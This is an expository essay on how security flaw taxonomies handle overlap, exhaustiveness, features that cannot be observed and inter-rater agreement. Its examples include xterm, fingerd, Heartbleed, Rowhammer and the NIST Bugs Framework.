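Even together, the categories do not cover every flaw. Krsul mentions one in TCP, the protocol that sets up connections on the Internet. The designers specified too few buffers for connections that a caller has started but not completed, so an attacker can fill them all and keep other callers out. A programmer who follows this design makes no mistake in the code. A classifier who can consider only the code must either file the flaw under code that is correct or leave it out.

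A more flexible rule would tell people to use the lowest level at which the flaw is visible. For TCP this is the design, and for xterm it seems to be the code. But "the code" is less definite than it sounds, as the Protection Analysis pattern for changing values shows. Roughly, the pattern reports an error when a program performs an operation M on something called X, and the value of X at that moment is neither the value it had before some earlier operation L nor the value it had after L. In symbols, where V(X) is the value of X:

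V(X) at M ≠ V(X) before L, and V(X) at M ≠ V(X) after L.

For xterm, L is the call to access and M is the call to open. If X is the file name, a string in xterm's memory, the pattern does not match, because the attacker never changes that string. If X is the file the name refers to, the pattern matches. Both readings are at the level of the code, and a person has to choose between them before applying the formula. The choice is easy here for anyone who already understands the flaw, but harder for someone searching for undiscovered flaws, which was the pattern's purpose.

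### Questions with two grounds of division

Krsul warns about questions such as whether a flaw is a race condition or a configuration problem. Such questions are a third source of overlap, because both answers can be true even when everyone agrees on the point of view and the level.

Krsul repeats an example from DeMillo and Mathur. In C, a single equals sign assigns a value and a double one compares two values, so a programmer who writes "if (a = 1)" instead of "if (a == 1)" changes the variable a by accident. A scheme by Ostrand and Weyuker has one category for errors in handling data and another for errors in decisions. The mistake fits both because it alters data and sits in the condition of a decision. The categories overlap because one refers to what the faulty code does and the other to where it is.

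The three schemes that Bishop and Bailey tested can each put one flaw in several categories, because the categories describe different aspects of a flaw. In Aslam's scheme, "access rights validation error" describes the check that failed, while "race condition" describes the circumstance that lets an attacker get past it. The xterm flaw fits both categories, even if an analyst considers only xterm. In RISOS, "incomplete parameter validation" describes a missing check, "implicit sharing" describes a harmful result, and "violable limit" describes a failure to enforce a limit stated in the manual. One flaw can easily fit all three.

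The way to avoid this overlap is to ask about one property at a time. In a list of threats attributed to Donn Parker, people must choose among access, disclosure, observation, copying and theft, although stealing data normally requires copying it. Krsul replaces the list with ten separate questions, each answered yes, no, does not apply, or unknown. Four are about actions, such as whether exploiting the flaw lets a user destroy something against policy, and six are about consequences, such as a change in the system's availability.

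Krsul's questions work well for flaws that a single list of categories handles badly. For example, an attacker who can overwrite the file that contains Unix itself both destroys data and puts the machine out of service, and a classifier using the questions records both effects. However, the flaw now has ten answers, where older schemes tried to give it one category. Someone who wants a single label, say for a chart, still has to decide which answer comes first.

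### Asking the questions in a fixed order

Aslam's tree makes that decision in advance. A classifier goes through the questions in order and stops at the first yes. If the questions are q₁, …, qₙ, each category contains the flaws that get their first yes at that question:

Cᵢ = {f ∈ F : qᵢ(f) = yes, and qⱼ(f) = no for every j < i}.

These categories cannot overlap. For example, C₂ requires a yes to the second question and C₅ requires a no, so no flaw can be in both. Any list of questions with definite answers can therefore produce exclusive categories, even if the questions overlap heavily.

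Aslam's tree tests for access validation errors, then serialization, then race conditions, though Aslam and colleagues acknowledge that many such decision processes are possible. If a classifier answers yes to all three for xterm, the flaw counts as an access validation error, but it would count as a race condition if the order were reversed. Either order puts the flaw in only one category, and nothing about the flaw is a reason to prefer one over the other.

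A fixed order also changes what the categories mean. "Race condition" now contains only the race conditions for which the answer to every earlier question was no, so anyone who searches the database for race conditions will miss some and count too few. The tree seems to put even Aslam's own example of a race condition, the xterm flaw, in a different category. Bishop and Bailey note that the flaw could have been classified as a race condition without the decision procedure.

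The procedure still does not give xterm a unique category, because the answers depend on the point of view. One question is whether the error occurred when a subject (a user or program) operated on an object outside its access domain. The answer is yes if the subject is the user, who has no right to change the password file, but no if it is the running copy of xterm, since root may write to anything. If the answer is yes, the classifier stops at access validation, the category Bishop and Bailey choose from xterm's point of view. If it is no, the classifier continues to serialization, which they choose from the operating system's point of view. From the attacker's point of view, they presumably leave the branch for coding faults at the start, because they attribute the ability to delete the file to wrong permissions.

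Bishop and Bailey ask for both a definite procedure for classifying flaws and a unique place for each flaw. Aslam provided a procedure. This was an advance on RISOS and Protection Analysis, which gave classifiers only descriptions and examples. But a procedure guarantees a unique result only if each of its questions has a unique answer, and Aslam did not say whose point of view to answer from. Adding the rule "the subject is always the user who started the program" would settle this question for xterm, but each of the other questions would need a similar rule, and the order of the questions would still be a matter of choice.

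The choice of category affects testing, because Aslam and colleagues recommend different tests for different categories. For access validation errors, they suggest methods that examine the conditions in a program and the paths that lead from them. For synchronization errors, they suggest planting a trap between two operations, such as xterm's access check and the start of its logging. A tester who followed the tree to "access validation error" would look for a wrongly written condition, but xterm's condition was written correctly, and its call to access returned the right result at the time.

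## Exhaustiveness when new kinds of flaw keep appearing

The xterm flaw had too many possible places in every scheme that Bishop and Bailey tested. A flaw can also have no place at all. This failure is harder to test for, because the flaw that would reveal it may still be undiscovered. Someone who calls a taxonomy exhaustive may be making any of three claims:

- it covers every flaw in its authors' sample, S;
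- it covers every flaw known at its date, K;
- it covers every possible flaw, U.

A scheme that covers all possible flaws also covers all known flaws and any sample of them, but covering a sample guarantees nothing beyond it. Anyone can check that a scheme covers a sample by going through the cases. It is harder to check that it covers all known flaws because nobody has a full list, and the claim may stop being true as people find more. A claim to cover all possible flaws can be refuted by one counterexample but not proved by any number of successes, so whoever makes it needs an argument about what flaws can be like.

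### Which claim each author makes

Landwehr and colleagues claimed little beyond their sample. They concentrated on operating systems and said that others should look for useful categories in databases, word processors and electronic mail. They also expected the mix of flaws to change as networks and applications became more important.

Howard and Longstaff define exhaustive categories as ones that include all possibilities, which is the strongest claim. They based their taxonomy mainly on theory and refined it using experience with CERT incidents.

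*AVOIDIT*, by Simmons, Ellis and colleagues, classifies attacks by how they get in, what they do to systems and information, what they target and how to defend against them. Simmons and colleagues list exhaustiveness among their requirements, but claim only to classify a vast majority of attacks. They leave out physical attacks and expect to add categories as new attacks appear.

Designers can also narrow the set of flaws a scheme has to cover. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy*, by Weber, Karger and Paradkar, is meant for people who build tools that search code for flaws. It therefore excludes configuration errors, which are not visible in code, and misuse of cryptography, which is easier to find in design documents. These exclusions are reasonable for that purpose, but an organization that wants to record all its flaws needs categories for the excluded ones too.

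The boldest claim is that of Lough, whose four categories are supposed to cover all computer attacks.

### Naming every kind of flaw

The most direct way to be exhaustive is to write a long list. Howard and Longstaff reprint one with 24 terms, from wiretapping to password sniffing, and mention two by the security researcher Fred Cohen, one from 1995 with 39 terms and one from 1997 with 96.

Cohen did not believe that such a list could ever be complete. In a passage that Howard and Longstaff quote, Cohen writes that people have produced encyclopedic volumes trying to list every problem, but the number of different problems is potentially infinite, so any list can serve only a limited purpose.

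This is a good objection to a list with one entry for each problem. It is weaker against categories, because a few categories can cover infinitely many things, as "even" and "odd" cover all the whole numbers. A complete taxonomy would be impossible only if there were infinitely many kinds of problem, and the number of kinds depends on how finely one divides them. For example, AVOIDIT separates stack buffer overflows from heap buffer overflows, while a coarser scheme would count them as one kind.

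But a list that stays specific has to keep growing. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) had almost 800 types and categories by the time of MITRE's *Introduction to Vulnerability Theory* (2009). *Toward a Periodic Table of Bugs* (2015), a set of slides from the American standards institute NIST, called the CWE by far the best dictionary of software weaknesses but found its coverage uneven. The CWE had no entries for mobile weaknesses, such as draining a phone's battery or abusing its GPS or microphone, although smartphones had been common for years.

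Howard and Longstaff argue that even a complete list would be unmanageably long and would not show how different attacks are related. A long list also makes it hard to recognize a new kind of flaw, because someone who finds no match among 800 entries may have missed the right entry rather than discovered something new.

### Adding an "other" category

An "other" category makes any scheme formally exhaustive, because it contains whatever the named categories C₁, …, Cₙ leave out:

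C_other = F \ (C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ).

It therefore has room even for flaws that nobody has found yet.

Landwehr and colleagues have three catch-all categories: one for accidental logic errors, one for deliberate flaws with no harmful intent, and one for locations in the operating system. The first two, which classify flaws by genesis, together hold nine flaws, almost as many as the ten in validation errors, the largest named category. This gives some support to Howard and Longstaff's complaint that the list may be incomplete.

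The label can also hide a pattern that someone has already noticed. One of the nine flaws is the debugging option in mail software that the 1988 worm used. Landwehr and colleagues explain that such flaws can arise when people write requirements for a feature without considering security. This pattern could have been its own category, and designers would then have known what to look for.

The "other/unknown" category for locations combines flaws in parts of the system that have no category with flaws whose location nobody could determine. Placing a flaw there therefore doesn't show whether the taxonomy needs another category or the flaw needs further investigation.

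Weber and colleagues defined their categories positively, because a category such as "other concurrency flaws" gives a tool builder little or no information about what to search for. They made an exception for flaws that depend too much on a particular application to fit anywhere else, so their table still ends with "other security flaw".

An "other" category can still be useful if people watch what goes into it. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, interviewed 15 incident response teams for *A good practice guide of using taxonomies in incident prevention and detection* (2016). It recommends revising a taxonomy when the "other" or "unknown" field starts to fill up with incidents of the same type. Its example is ransomware, which locks a victim's data and demands payment. ENISA found that taxonomies at the time lacked explicit fields for it.

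The condition that the incidents be of the same type matters because an "other" category may also grow when reports become vaguer or classifiers rush. Somebody therefore has to read the cases before adding a category, which is impossible if the record contains only the word "other".

### Four broad categories: VERDICT

Lough achieved coverage by making the categories very broad. VERDICT stands for Validation Exposure Randomness Deallocation Improper Conditions Taxonomy. Simmons and colleagues explain its four categories roughly as follows:

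- **Improper validation:** the system fails to check or constrain data. This category also includes poor physical security.
- **Improper exposure:** the system reveals information that helps someone, directly or indirectly, to exploit a flaw.
- **Improper randomness:** the system uses randomness badly, which matters most in cryptography. A secret key that an attacker can predict is an example.
- **Improper deallocation:** the system does not properly destroy data that it no longer needs. Searching through an organization's trash for documents, known as dumpster diving, also belongs here.

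A flaw may have more than one of these characteristics, so a classifier answers four yes/no questions, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations of answers. VERDICT is exhaustive if no flaw ever gets a no to all four questions.

Lough argues for this from history, looking for what lists and taxonomies of attacks from the previous thirty years have in common. Lough also holds that most successful attacks exploit the same errors that had troubled computers throughout that period. If the same few errors keep coming back, four categories that cover past attacks should also cover future ones.

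This is a reasonable argument that most new attacks will fit, but it cannot show that all of them will, because the lists contain only attacks that someone had already thought of. Lough also applied VERDICT to the IEEE 802.11 protocol for wireless networks and found numerous vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that the four categories help people find flaws in a new system, but weaker evidence that they are exhaustive, since a person who searches for four kinds of flaw will mostly find those kinds.

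Bazaz and Arthur's *On Vulnerabilities, Constraints and Assumptions* instead bases its taxonomy on a model of how programs use resources such as memory. In this model, attackers exploit a program by violating the constraints that these resources impose or the assumptions that people have made about their use. A taxonomy derived from a model can be complete for everything the model describes, but its coverage of real flaws depends on whether the model leaves anything out, which its designers may not know.

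### Testing VERDICT on old and new attacks

VERDICT covers the xterm flaw as improper validation, because xterm checked a file name and then opened whatever file the name referred to by then. The flaw does not involve randomness, and the attack changes the password file without needing to reveal anything secret. If one looks at the flaw from the attacker's side, as Bishop and Bailey did with Protection Analysis, it could also count as improper deallocation, but one matching category is enough for coverage.

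The fingerd flaw is also improper validation, because fingerd never checked the length of its input. Simmons and colleagues classify two later attacks on buffer overflows, the Slammer worm of 2003 and attacks on a Windows flaw from 2008, as both improper validation and improper exposure. If we classify fingerd the same way, its description differs from xterm's only in adding improper exposure. A programmer could not tell from these descriptions that fingerd needs a length limit and that xterm's check comes too early. Simmons and colleagues likewise find VERDICT too general to describe Slammer usefully.

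Broad categories cause the same trouble in current databases. *Improper Input Validation*, a 2026 page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, shows 17,287 vulnerabilities under that one CWE category and marks the category as "discouraged".

Rowhammer, which researchers described publicly in 2014, is a better test of whether VERDICT covers new kinds of attack than Slammer and the Windows attacks. Those also came after VERDICT, but they relied on buffer overflows, which were already well known in 1988. Computer memory stores bits as small electric charges in closely packed rows. A program that accesses certain rows often enough in a short time can disturb the charges in a neighboring row and change bits it has no right to modify. An attacker who changes the right bit, for example in the tables that record which memory each program may use, can take control of the machine.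 This can work even if the software has no bugs and the attacker makes only accesses that the system permits.

The flaw clearly does not misuse randomness or depend on data left behind after use, which settles two of the four questions. Exposure also fits poorly, because the flaw's basic effect is to change data, not reveal it. The remaining question is validation, but no check returned a wrong result, since the program was entitled to access the rows it accessed. A defender of VERDICT could reply that the memory should have limited how often a program may access one row, and that the missing limit is a kind of improper validation.

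VERDICT's definition of improper validation is loose enough to include Rowhammer. But on that reading almost any flaw counts as improper validation, because one can describe almost any missing defense as a missing check. VERDICT then covers Rowhammer mostly because "validation" has come to mean whatever would have prevented the attack. On a stricter reading, Rowhammer fits none of the four categories, and VERDICT is not exhaustive.

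### Letting the scheme grow

Another option is to extend the scheme whenever a case does not fit, as Simmons and colleagues allow for in AVOIDIT. Suppose a taxonomy classifies animals by body covering and permits only fur, hair and scales. A bird does not fit, so the taxonomy's maintainers should add feathers.

Under this approach, a taxonomy covers what people know at a given time, and they extend it as they learn more. A missing category is useful information if somebody notices it, so the classifier must be free to answer "feathers". If the form accepts only the three original answers, a hurried zoologist may classify feathers as a kind of scale, and nobody will learn that the list of answers was incomplete.

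Aslam's scheme has a place for some very different faults only because it puts them in the same category. Weber and colleagues complain that it allows only two kinds of coding fault, synchronization errors and condition validation errors. They also point out that it groups errors created by faulty compilers with misunderstandings about how a program should handle exceptions, the unusual events that interrupt its normal work.

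Adding a category to a taxonomy also changes what the old records mean. If a database adds "ransomware" this year, last year's cases remain under "other" or a neighboring category until someone reclassifies them. A chart of the two years would show a sudden outbreak of ransomware even if the number of attacks had stayed the same. ENISA recommends a central repository of taxonomies and their versions, which would at least show which categories were available when someone classified an incident.

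### Coverage and the detection of new kinds

Bishop and Bailey want a taxonomy to help people detect new vulnerabilities. A new vulnerability can be another instance of a known kind, such as a second server that calls `gets`, or it can be of a kind that nobody has seen before. Good coverage helps people find new instances of known kinds, because they can use the category to work out what to look for. The most direct sign of a new kind is a vulnerability that doesn't fit any existing category.

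A taxonomy's named categories cannot both cover every possible flaw and reveal a new kind of flaw by leaving it out. If they cover every possible flaw, any new kind will fit one of them, so a failure to fit can never alert anyone to it. A flaw can reveal a gap only by fitting none of the categories, in which case they are not exhaustive.

An "other" category makes a scheme exhaustive only as a whole. The named categories remain incomplete, so a flaw placed in "other" can still attract attention. VERDICT has no such category. If its users read "validation" broadly enough to include Rowhammer, they will record it as one more validation error among thousands.

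People may still recognize that Rowhammer is new by reading how it works, but they cannot tell this from its category alone. This limitation matters most when they rely on counts or automatic sorting and do not read every report.

A taxonomy with several levels can keep some of both advantages. Its top level can be broad enough to cover nearly everything, while the level below lists specific kinds. Improper validation, for instance, might include entries for a missing length check and a check made too early. A classifier who read "improper validation" broadly could put Rowhammer there, but would find no suitable entry below it and could report the gap. This works only if classifiers may answer "none of these" at the lower level and somebody reviews the cases where they do.

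## Features that cannot be observed or are loosely defined

Even clear, separate categories fail if a classifier can't answer the question used to choose between them. For example, a classifier can't tell from the source code of fingerd whether someone left out the length check on purpose.

Krsul's four requirements for features (objectivity, determinism, repeatability and specificity) are meant to exclude questions with no definite answer. Krsul applied them to earlier schemes and found that many relied on such questions. Some of the answers exist only in a programmer's mind. Others were never recorded, change over time, or depend on a choice that nobody has made yet.

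### The programmer's intentions

Landwehr and colleagues knew that their genesis categories had this problem. They called characterizing intention "tricky" and gave the example of a remote debugging feature that also works as a trapdoor. The programmer intended the feature but not the flaw, so they classed such cases as intentional but not malicious. They also conceded that someone could disguise a malicious flaw as an accident. But they thought people could tell the two apart in practice, since nobody is likely to create a Trojan horse by accident. In a 1993 version of their paper, which Krsul quotes, they wrote that the distinction should be easy to make, but in the 1994 version they wrote only that it should be possible.

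Krsul objects that no procedure exists for determining genesis, so the feature is neither objective nor specific. This objection is stronger for a missing check, which offers no evidence of purpose, than for most of the malicious flaws in the sample. Of those ten flaws, nine are Trojan horses and one is a logic bomb. Seven of the Trojan horses copy themselves into other programs, which leaves little doubt about their purpose.

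Most errors in classifying flaws by genesis are probably malicious flaws recorded as accidental, because malicious flaws can be well disguised and few accidents look like sabotage. Counts by genesis will therefore tend to understate the number of malicious flaws. An organization was supposed to use these counts to choose between more code review and more trustworthy programmers.

Sometimes the classifier knows what the programmer was thinking. For more than ten years, Donald Knuth logged the errors fixed in TeX, his typesetting program, and sorted them by the kind of mistake. Krsul uses an example to show why other people would struggle to use the same categories. A program is meant to determine which of two words is the beginning of the other. Given "log" and "login", it compares only the first three letters, finds no difference, and wrongly reports that "login" is the beginning of "log".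 It uses `strncmp`, a C function that compares a limited number of characters, where `strcmp`, which compares whole strings, would have worked.

Knuth called an error a "blunder or botch" if the programmer knew the right function but typed the wrong one, a "language liability" if the programmer misunderstood the function, and "algorithm awry" if the method itself was wrong. The faulty code is identical in all three cases. Knuth could apply these categories to his own errors, but an outsider would have to ask the programmer, who may not remember.

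### Missing records

Investigators often don't learn who carried out an attack. In Howard's 1997 scheme, the attacker is the first of five links in the description of an attack. Krsul points out that, according to Howard's own thesis, only 0.8 percent of the attacks observed by CERT came with this information. A classifier could therefore fill in the first link for very few of them.

Howard's scheme can still work if classifiers may leave the first link, the attacker, blank and fill in the others. But any statistics about attackers would then be based on a tiny and probably unusual group, most of whom presumably got caught or made themselves known.

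Landwehr and colleagues wanted to separate flaws in a system's requirements, which state what it must do, from flaws in its specifications, which state how. They lacked the information to do this in many cases, so they used one category for both. It holds 22 of the 50 flaws, more than any other time-of-introduction category. Merging the two makes the classification more reliable, but it doesn't show designers which of the two documents needs more care.

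Another of their rules makes the category depend on which documents the classifier has. They assign a flaw to the source code if it appears there and they cannot confirm that the code matches the specification. Someone who later finds the specification may have to move the flaw to another category, even though the program has not changed.

### Answers that change over time

Longstaff's 1997 scheme classifies flaws by how easy they are to exploit, which depends partly on whether attack scripts exist. Krsul objects that someone classifying a flaw can't know whether a script has already been written, and that one may appear later. Ease of exploitation therefore depends on the date as well as the flaw, but the scheme records it as if it depended on the flaw alone.

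Adding a date solves part of the problem. "No public script known on 1 May 1998" stays correct even if someone publishes a script on 2 May. The dated entry still does not cover scripts that attackers share only among themselves.

A flaw can also disappear from a program and return. Matt Bishop's 1995 taxonomy of Unix flaws classifies each flaw on six axes, one of which is its time of introduction. Let v be the latest version of the program with the flaw. Bishop's rule then has three cases:

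- **During development:** the flaw exists in all versions up to v.
- **During maintenance:** there is a version u before which no version had the flaw, and the flaw exists in versions from u to v.
- **During operation:** the flaw depends only on the operation of the program.

Krsul imagines a flaw in the code of only versions 1.1 and 3.1, so v is 3.1. If there was a version 2.0, it did not have the flaw, which rules out "during development". For "during maintenance", u would have to be 1.1, the first version with the flaw, but 2.0 lies between 1.1 and 3.1. "During operation" doesn't apply because the flaw is in the code, so the flaw has no category.

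Krsul notes that one could also read the second case as requiring the flaw in only *some* versions from u to v, and then the flaw fits. Bishop's wording allows both readings, so the category depends on the reader. This flaw, unlike a programmer's intention, can be fully observed, and adding the word "some" would settle how to classify it. But the classification would then not show that the flaw entered the program twice. Recording each appearance separately would be more informative, because developers could see that an earlier repair had been lost.

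### Answers that depend on a choice

DeMillo and Mathur's scheme classifies a fault by its repair, so the fault has no settled category until someone chooses a repair. All three repairs of Krsul's overlong loop stop the program from writing outside the array, but they don't all keep the same values. If the array has 10 places, the loop writes 11 values. A longer array keeps all 11, while the other two repairs drop the last one. The best repair depends on how many values the program was supposed to store, which the faulty code does not show.

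People can classify a fault by its repair once a programmer has issued one. Krsul adds that vendors often withhold the details, so outsiders may still be unable to classify the fault this way. If two companies use the same faulty code and repair it differently, the same fault ends up in two categories.

### Terms without an agreed meaning

Some questions lack a definite answer only because they contain an undefined term. One question in another of Longstaff's classifications is whether an attacker needs privileged access. On Unix, everyone would count root as a privileged account, but people may disagree about bin, an account used for system programs. Defining privileged accounts as those with user or group number 0 would settle the question, since anyone can look up the numbers.

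Bishop's 1995 taxonomy counts the minimum number of components needed to exploit a flaw, but does not define a component. In Bishop's examples, a component may be a running program, such as mkdir, or a back door inside the login program. Bishop meant the count to show how many programs' records an investigator must examine to discover an attack. Krsul objects that it is unclear how a back door would appear in such records.

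One criterion in a scheme by Perry and Wallich is whether the attacker is inside or outside the organization. Krsul tests it on a flaw in how web browsers handled applets, small Java programs that a browser downloads and runs. Browsers were supposed to let an applet connect only to the computer it came from, but they accepted any address listed under that computer's name, and an attacker could control the list. By adding the address of a machine behind a company's firewall, the attacker could make an applet on an employee's computer connect to that machine. The applet came from outside but ran inside, so either classification is defensible.

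To classify flaws by the threat they pose, one must decide how many steps of an attack to count. A flaw that displays a user's encrypted password seems to threaten only confidentiality. But an attacker might decrypt the password, log in, find an administrator's encrypted password, decrypt that too and become root, who can change anything. Krsul argues that without a limit on the number of steps, most Unix flaws threaten nearly everything. Krsul therefore asks only about the immediate threat. This makes the answers more definite but leaves out later damage, which may be what worries an administrator most.

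### Whether something is a flaw at all

All these problems arise after someone has decided that there is a flaw to classify, and that decision depends on the policy. Krsul uses the term "expected policy" for the rules that users expect the system and its programs to enforce, which may differ from those that the operating system enforces.

The Java virtual machine, for example, runs applets in a "sandbox" with its own rules about what they may use. If the sandbox fails, a hostile applet can access all the user's files. The operating system allows this because it cannot distinguish the applet from the virtual machine, which runs with the user's rights. The access therefore violates the sandbox's rules but not the operating system's.

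The set F of flaws to classify therefore depends on the policy P, and should be written F(P). The sandbox failure belongs to F(P) if P includes the sandbox's rules, but not if P includes only the operating system's. Two people with different policies can disagree about whether a failure is a flaw before they consider any category.

Krsul's own questions about threats have the same problem. Five of the ten are about whether something can happen "in violation of expected policy", such as a user destroying data. An expectation is also a fact about people's minds, and often nobody has written it down, so these questions meet Krsul's requirement of objectivity only if someone first records what users expect.

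Engle, Whalen and colleagues (2006) encountered the same difficulty when they tried to create a classification scheme. In *A Practical Formalism for Vulnerability Comparison*, they report that ambiguous or conflicting ideas of security, policy, vulnerabilities and exploits were a significant obstacle. They responded with a framework that formally defines these terms, focusing on what happens while a program runs. Such definitions can help two analysts who share a policy reach the same verdict, but someone must still supply that policy.

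### The NIST Bugs Framework

The Bugs Framework, a NIST project, tries to remove the ambiguity by defining weaknesses much more precisely. It starts from operations, the smallest pieces of code that can turn an input into a wrong output, such as verifying a value, moving a pointer (a stored memory address) or reading from memory (Bojanova, 2024, *Bugs Framework (BF)*).

A weakness has one cause, one operation and one consequence:

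⟨cause, operation⟩ → consequence

The cause of a weakness is either a bug, which is a defect in the operation itself, or a fault, which is a defect in what the operation works on, such as a wrong size. The consequence is an error, which may become the fault that causes the next weakness or may be a final error that an attacker can exploit. A vulnerability is a chain of weaknesses that ends in a final error. To resolve it, a programmer must fix the bug that starts the chain, or the initial fault if defective hardware caused it.

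The framework groups weaknesses into classes by their operations, and no two classes share an operation. For example, Data Validation contains Validate and Sanitize, while Memory Use contains Initialize Object, Read, Write and Clear.

Each class also has rules about which combinations make sense. For example, a wrong size can cause a write to overflow a buffer, but not to read too much. A formal grammar determines how analysts may combine weaknesses into chains.

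### Heartbleed in the framework

Bojanova's main example is Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. One computer could send another a short "heartbeat" message and ask for its contents back. The message stated its own length, which OpenSSL did not check against the actual length. If the stated length was greater, OpenSSL sent back the message and whatever came after it in memory, up to 64 kilobytes at a time. This extra data could include passwords and secret keys.

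The framework describes this as a chain of three weaknesses:

1. ⟨Missing Code, Verify⟩ → Inconsistent Value. OpenSSL does not check the stated length.
2. ⟨Wrong Size, Reposition⟩ → Overbound Pointer. The copying routine uses that length and moves its pointer past the end of the message.
3. ⟨Overbound Pointer, Read⟩ → Buffer Over-Read. The routine reads the data it finds there.

A second chain explains why there were secrets to read. It consists of one weakness, ⟨Missing Code, Clear⟩ → Not Cleared Object, which means a program left sensitive data in memory after it had finished using the data. The two chains together lead to a failure called information exposure.

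The National Vulnerability Database, NIST's database of publicly reported flaws, labels Heartbleed only as an out-of-bounds read, which corresponds to the last step of the first chain. The framework also records the missing check, so an analyst does not have to choose between the cause and the result. It also limits the analyst's options, since Bojanova's software suggests only two possible weaknesses, a wrong size or a wrong index, for the step before the over-read.

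The second chain is less certain. Bojanova infers another coding error from the fact that sensitive data remained in memory. But a server needs some secrets in memory while it is using them, and failing to clear those is not a bug. Even when a program no longer needs the data, the duty to clear them comes from a security requirement. The framework defines a failure as a violation of such a requirement, so it still depends on an outside policy.

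### What the precision guarantees

Bojanova writes that the grammar guarantees an unambiguous language. In formal language theory, this means that each correctly formed expression has only one structure, so a reader of the Heartbleed chain cannot mistake which cause belongs to which operation. But the grammar cannot ensure that two analysts will write the same chain for the same code.

The fingerd flaw could fit either of two classes. The framework puts validating data, which means checking their form, and verifying them, which means checking their meaning, in different classes. It lists checking length as a way to validate data, so the missing check could be a failure to validate. But a request of 536 characters was too long only in relation to the 512 bytes that fingerd had set aside, which suggests a failure to verify, as in Heartbleed. Bojanova's own text at one point places Verify under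 Data Validation instead of Data Verification. This is probably a slip, but it shows how easily people can confuse the two.

The framework also relies partly on fixes, since Bojanova recommends locating a bug by comparing the code before and after the fix. The public fix for Heartbleed discards any message whose stated length doesn't match the data, which supports the choice of a missing check as the first weakness. But as of June 2024, the database linked to repaired code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for only 10,275 of the 118,375 flaws that Bojanova had matched to the framework, or about 9 percent. Bojanova expects the method to help with the others too, but analysts will have less evidence for choosing among possible chains.

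According to Bojanova, those 118,375 flaws were 64 percent of the flaws that the database had labeled with a CWE type. The framework's classes for input checks, memory and data types matched 289 of the 938 CWE types, or 31 percent. The classes cover a larger share of flaws than of types because injection and memory errors are so common. The xterm flaw is harder to place because none of these classes includes opening a file as an operation.

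On the project's home page, *NIST Bugs Framework (BF)*, Bojanova calls the framework's coverage complete and free of overlap and reports that the US government has filed a patent application for it. The page still recommends citing the 2024 publication. In a March 2026 NIST poster, Bojanova (2026) plans to combine the framework with the National Vulnerability Database and make it the standard for specifying vulnerabilities. The poster reports that 60 percent of more than 200,000 labeled flaws match the classes for input checks and memory. These figures measure how many flaws the framework can describe, not whether its descriptions are repeatable.

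## Whether different people choose the same category

The simplest way to measure repeatability is to have two people classify the same flaws separately and count how often they choose the same category. If they match on 70 of 100 flaws, their percentage agreement is 70%. But people also match by chance. Two people who chose between two categories by tossing coins would agree on about half the flaws.

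### Correcting for luck

Kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes luck into account:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of matches, and Pₑ is the share that chance would produce. Kappa is 1 if two people always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often.

Suppose two analysts sort 100 flaws into validation errors, race conditions and configuration errors, and agree on 70. Both use the three categories for 50, 30 and 20 percent of the flaws. If they had assigned categories at random at those rates, both would have said "validation error" for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent of the flaws, "race condition" for 9 percent and "configuration error" for 4 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 38 percent, and

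κ = (0.70 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.52.

The analysts' agreement exceeded chance by about half of the maximum possible amount. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect.

Kappa can be low even when people nearly always agree. In *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023), a study from outside security, pairs of people labeled app reviews and agreed 95 percent of the time on average, but kappa was only moderate. This happens when one answer is far more common than the rest. If two analysts both put 95 percent of flaws in one category and 5 percent in another, they would agree on 90.5 percent by chance, so actual agreement of 95 percent gives a kappa of only 0.47. Researchers should therefore report both percent agreement and kappa.

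Correcting for chance agreement makes little difference when there are many possible answers. For *VICBench* (2026), two annotators looked for the code change that had introduced each of 100 flaws, and they picked the same change for 71 of them. They typically had more than a thousand changes to choose from, so chance agreement was only 1.15 percent. Kappa was 0.707, almost the same as the uncorrected agreement of 0.71.

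### Ten opinions about Howard's scheme

Howard's scheme, which describes an attack as a chain from attacker to objective, was an early candidate for a test of repeatability. In *An Analysis of the Computer and Network Attack Taxonomy*, a master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, Daigle (2001) asked people with a background in computer security whether the scheme met Howard's six criteria. Daigle sent out 18 questionnaires about the 1997 version and got ten back. Seven of those ten respondents then answered questions about the 1998 version. Respondents chose from four levels of agreement, with no neutral option.

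| Criterion | 1997 version: agree / disagree | 1998 version: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 6 / 4 | 5 / 2 |
| Exhaustive | 6 / 4 | 6 / 1 |
| Unambiguous | 6 / 4 | 6 / 1 |
| Repeatable | 6 / 3 | 6 / 1 |
| Accepted | 8 / 1 | 7 / 0 |
| Useful | 10 / 0 | 7 / 0 |

The statements about the 1997 version received no "strongly agree" answers, while those about the 1998 version received 13. Daigle concluded that both versions were satisfactory and that the respondents seemed to prefer the later one. This is weak evidence because so few people took part, and the three who did not reply the second time may have liked the scheme less.

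The questionnaire measured opinion, because nobody classified an incident. Six respondents thought that the 1997 categories did not overlap, but a majority cannot settle that question. One respondent gave a counterexample in which the same hacker could be both a terrorist working for an enemy nation and a vandal causing frivolous damage. When respondents answered the question about repeatability, they were predicting what would happen if people used the scheme. Their answers about usefulness are more informative, because they were the kind of people who might use the scheme. All four who thought the categories overlapped still called it useful.

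Daigle knew that opinions were not enough and called for "operational testing", in which people would apply the scheme to actual incident reports. Daigle had asked the CERT Coordination Center, the Air Force's response team and some local organizations for incident data, but all refused for security or confidentiality reasons.

Daigle also compared the scheme with the forms that six response teams used to collect reports. None of the forms had a question explicitly about who the attacker was, and only the Defense Department's had one about the attacker's objective. Even with the reports, testers would often have had to guess the attacker and the objective, which are the first and last links of the chain.

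### Two people and the same flaws

Few controlled studies seem to have had several people independently classify the same security flaws. Most available figures on agreement come from pairs of researchers checking their own labels before using them for something else.

In *A Fly in the Ointment* (2022), a software engineering expert and a cybersecurity expert classified flaws in smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. The two had created the categories together. On a random tenth of the data, their kappa was 0.60. By the time they had labeled 60 percent, it was above 0.90, and it stayed there until the end.

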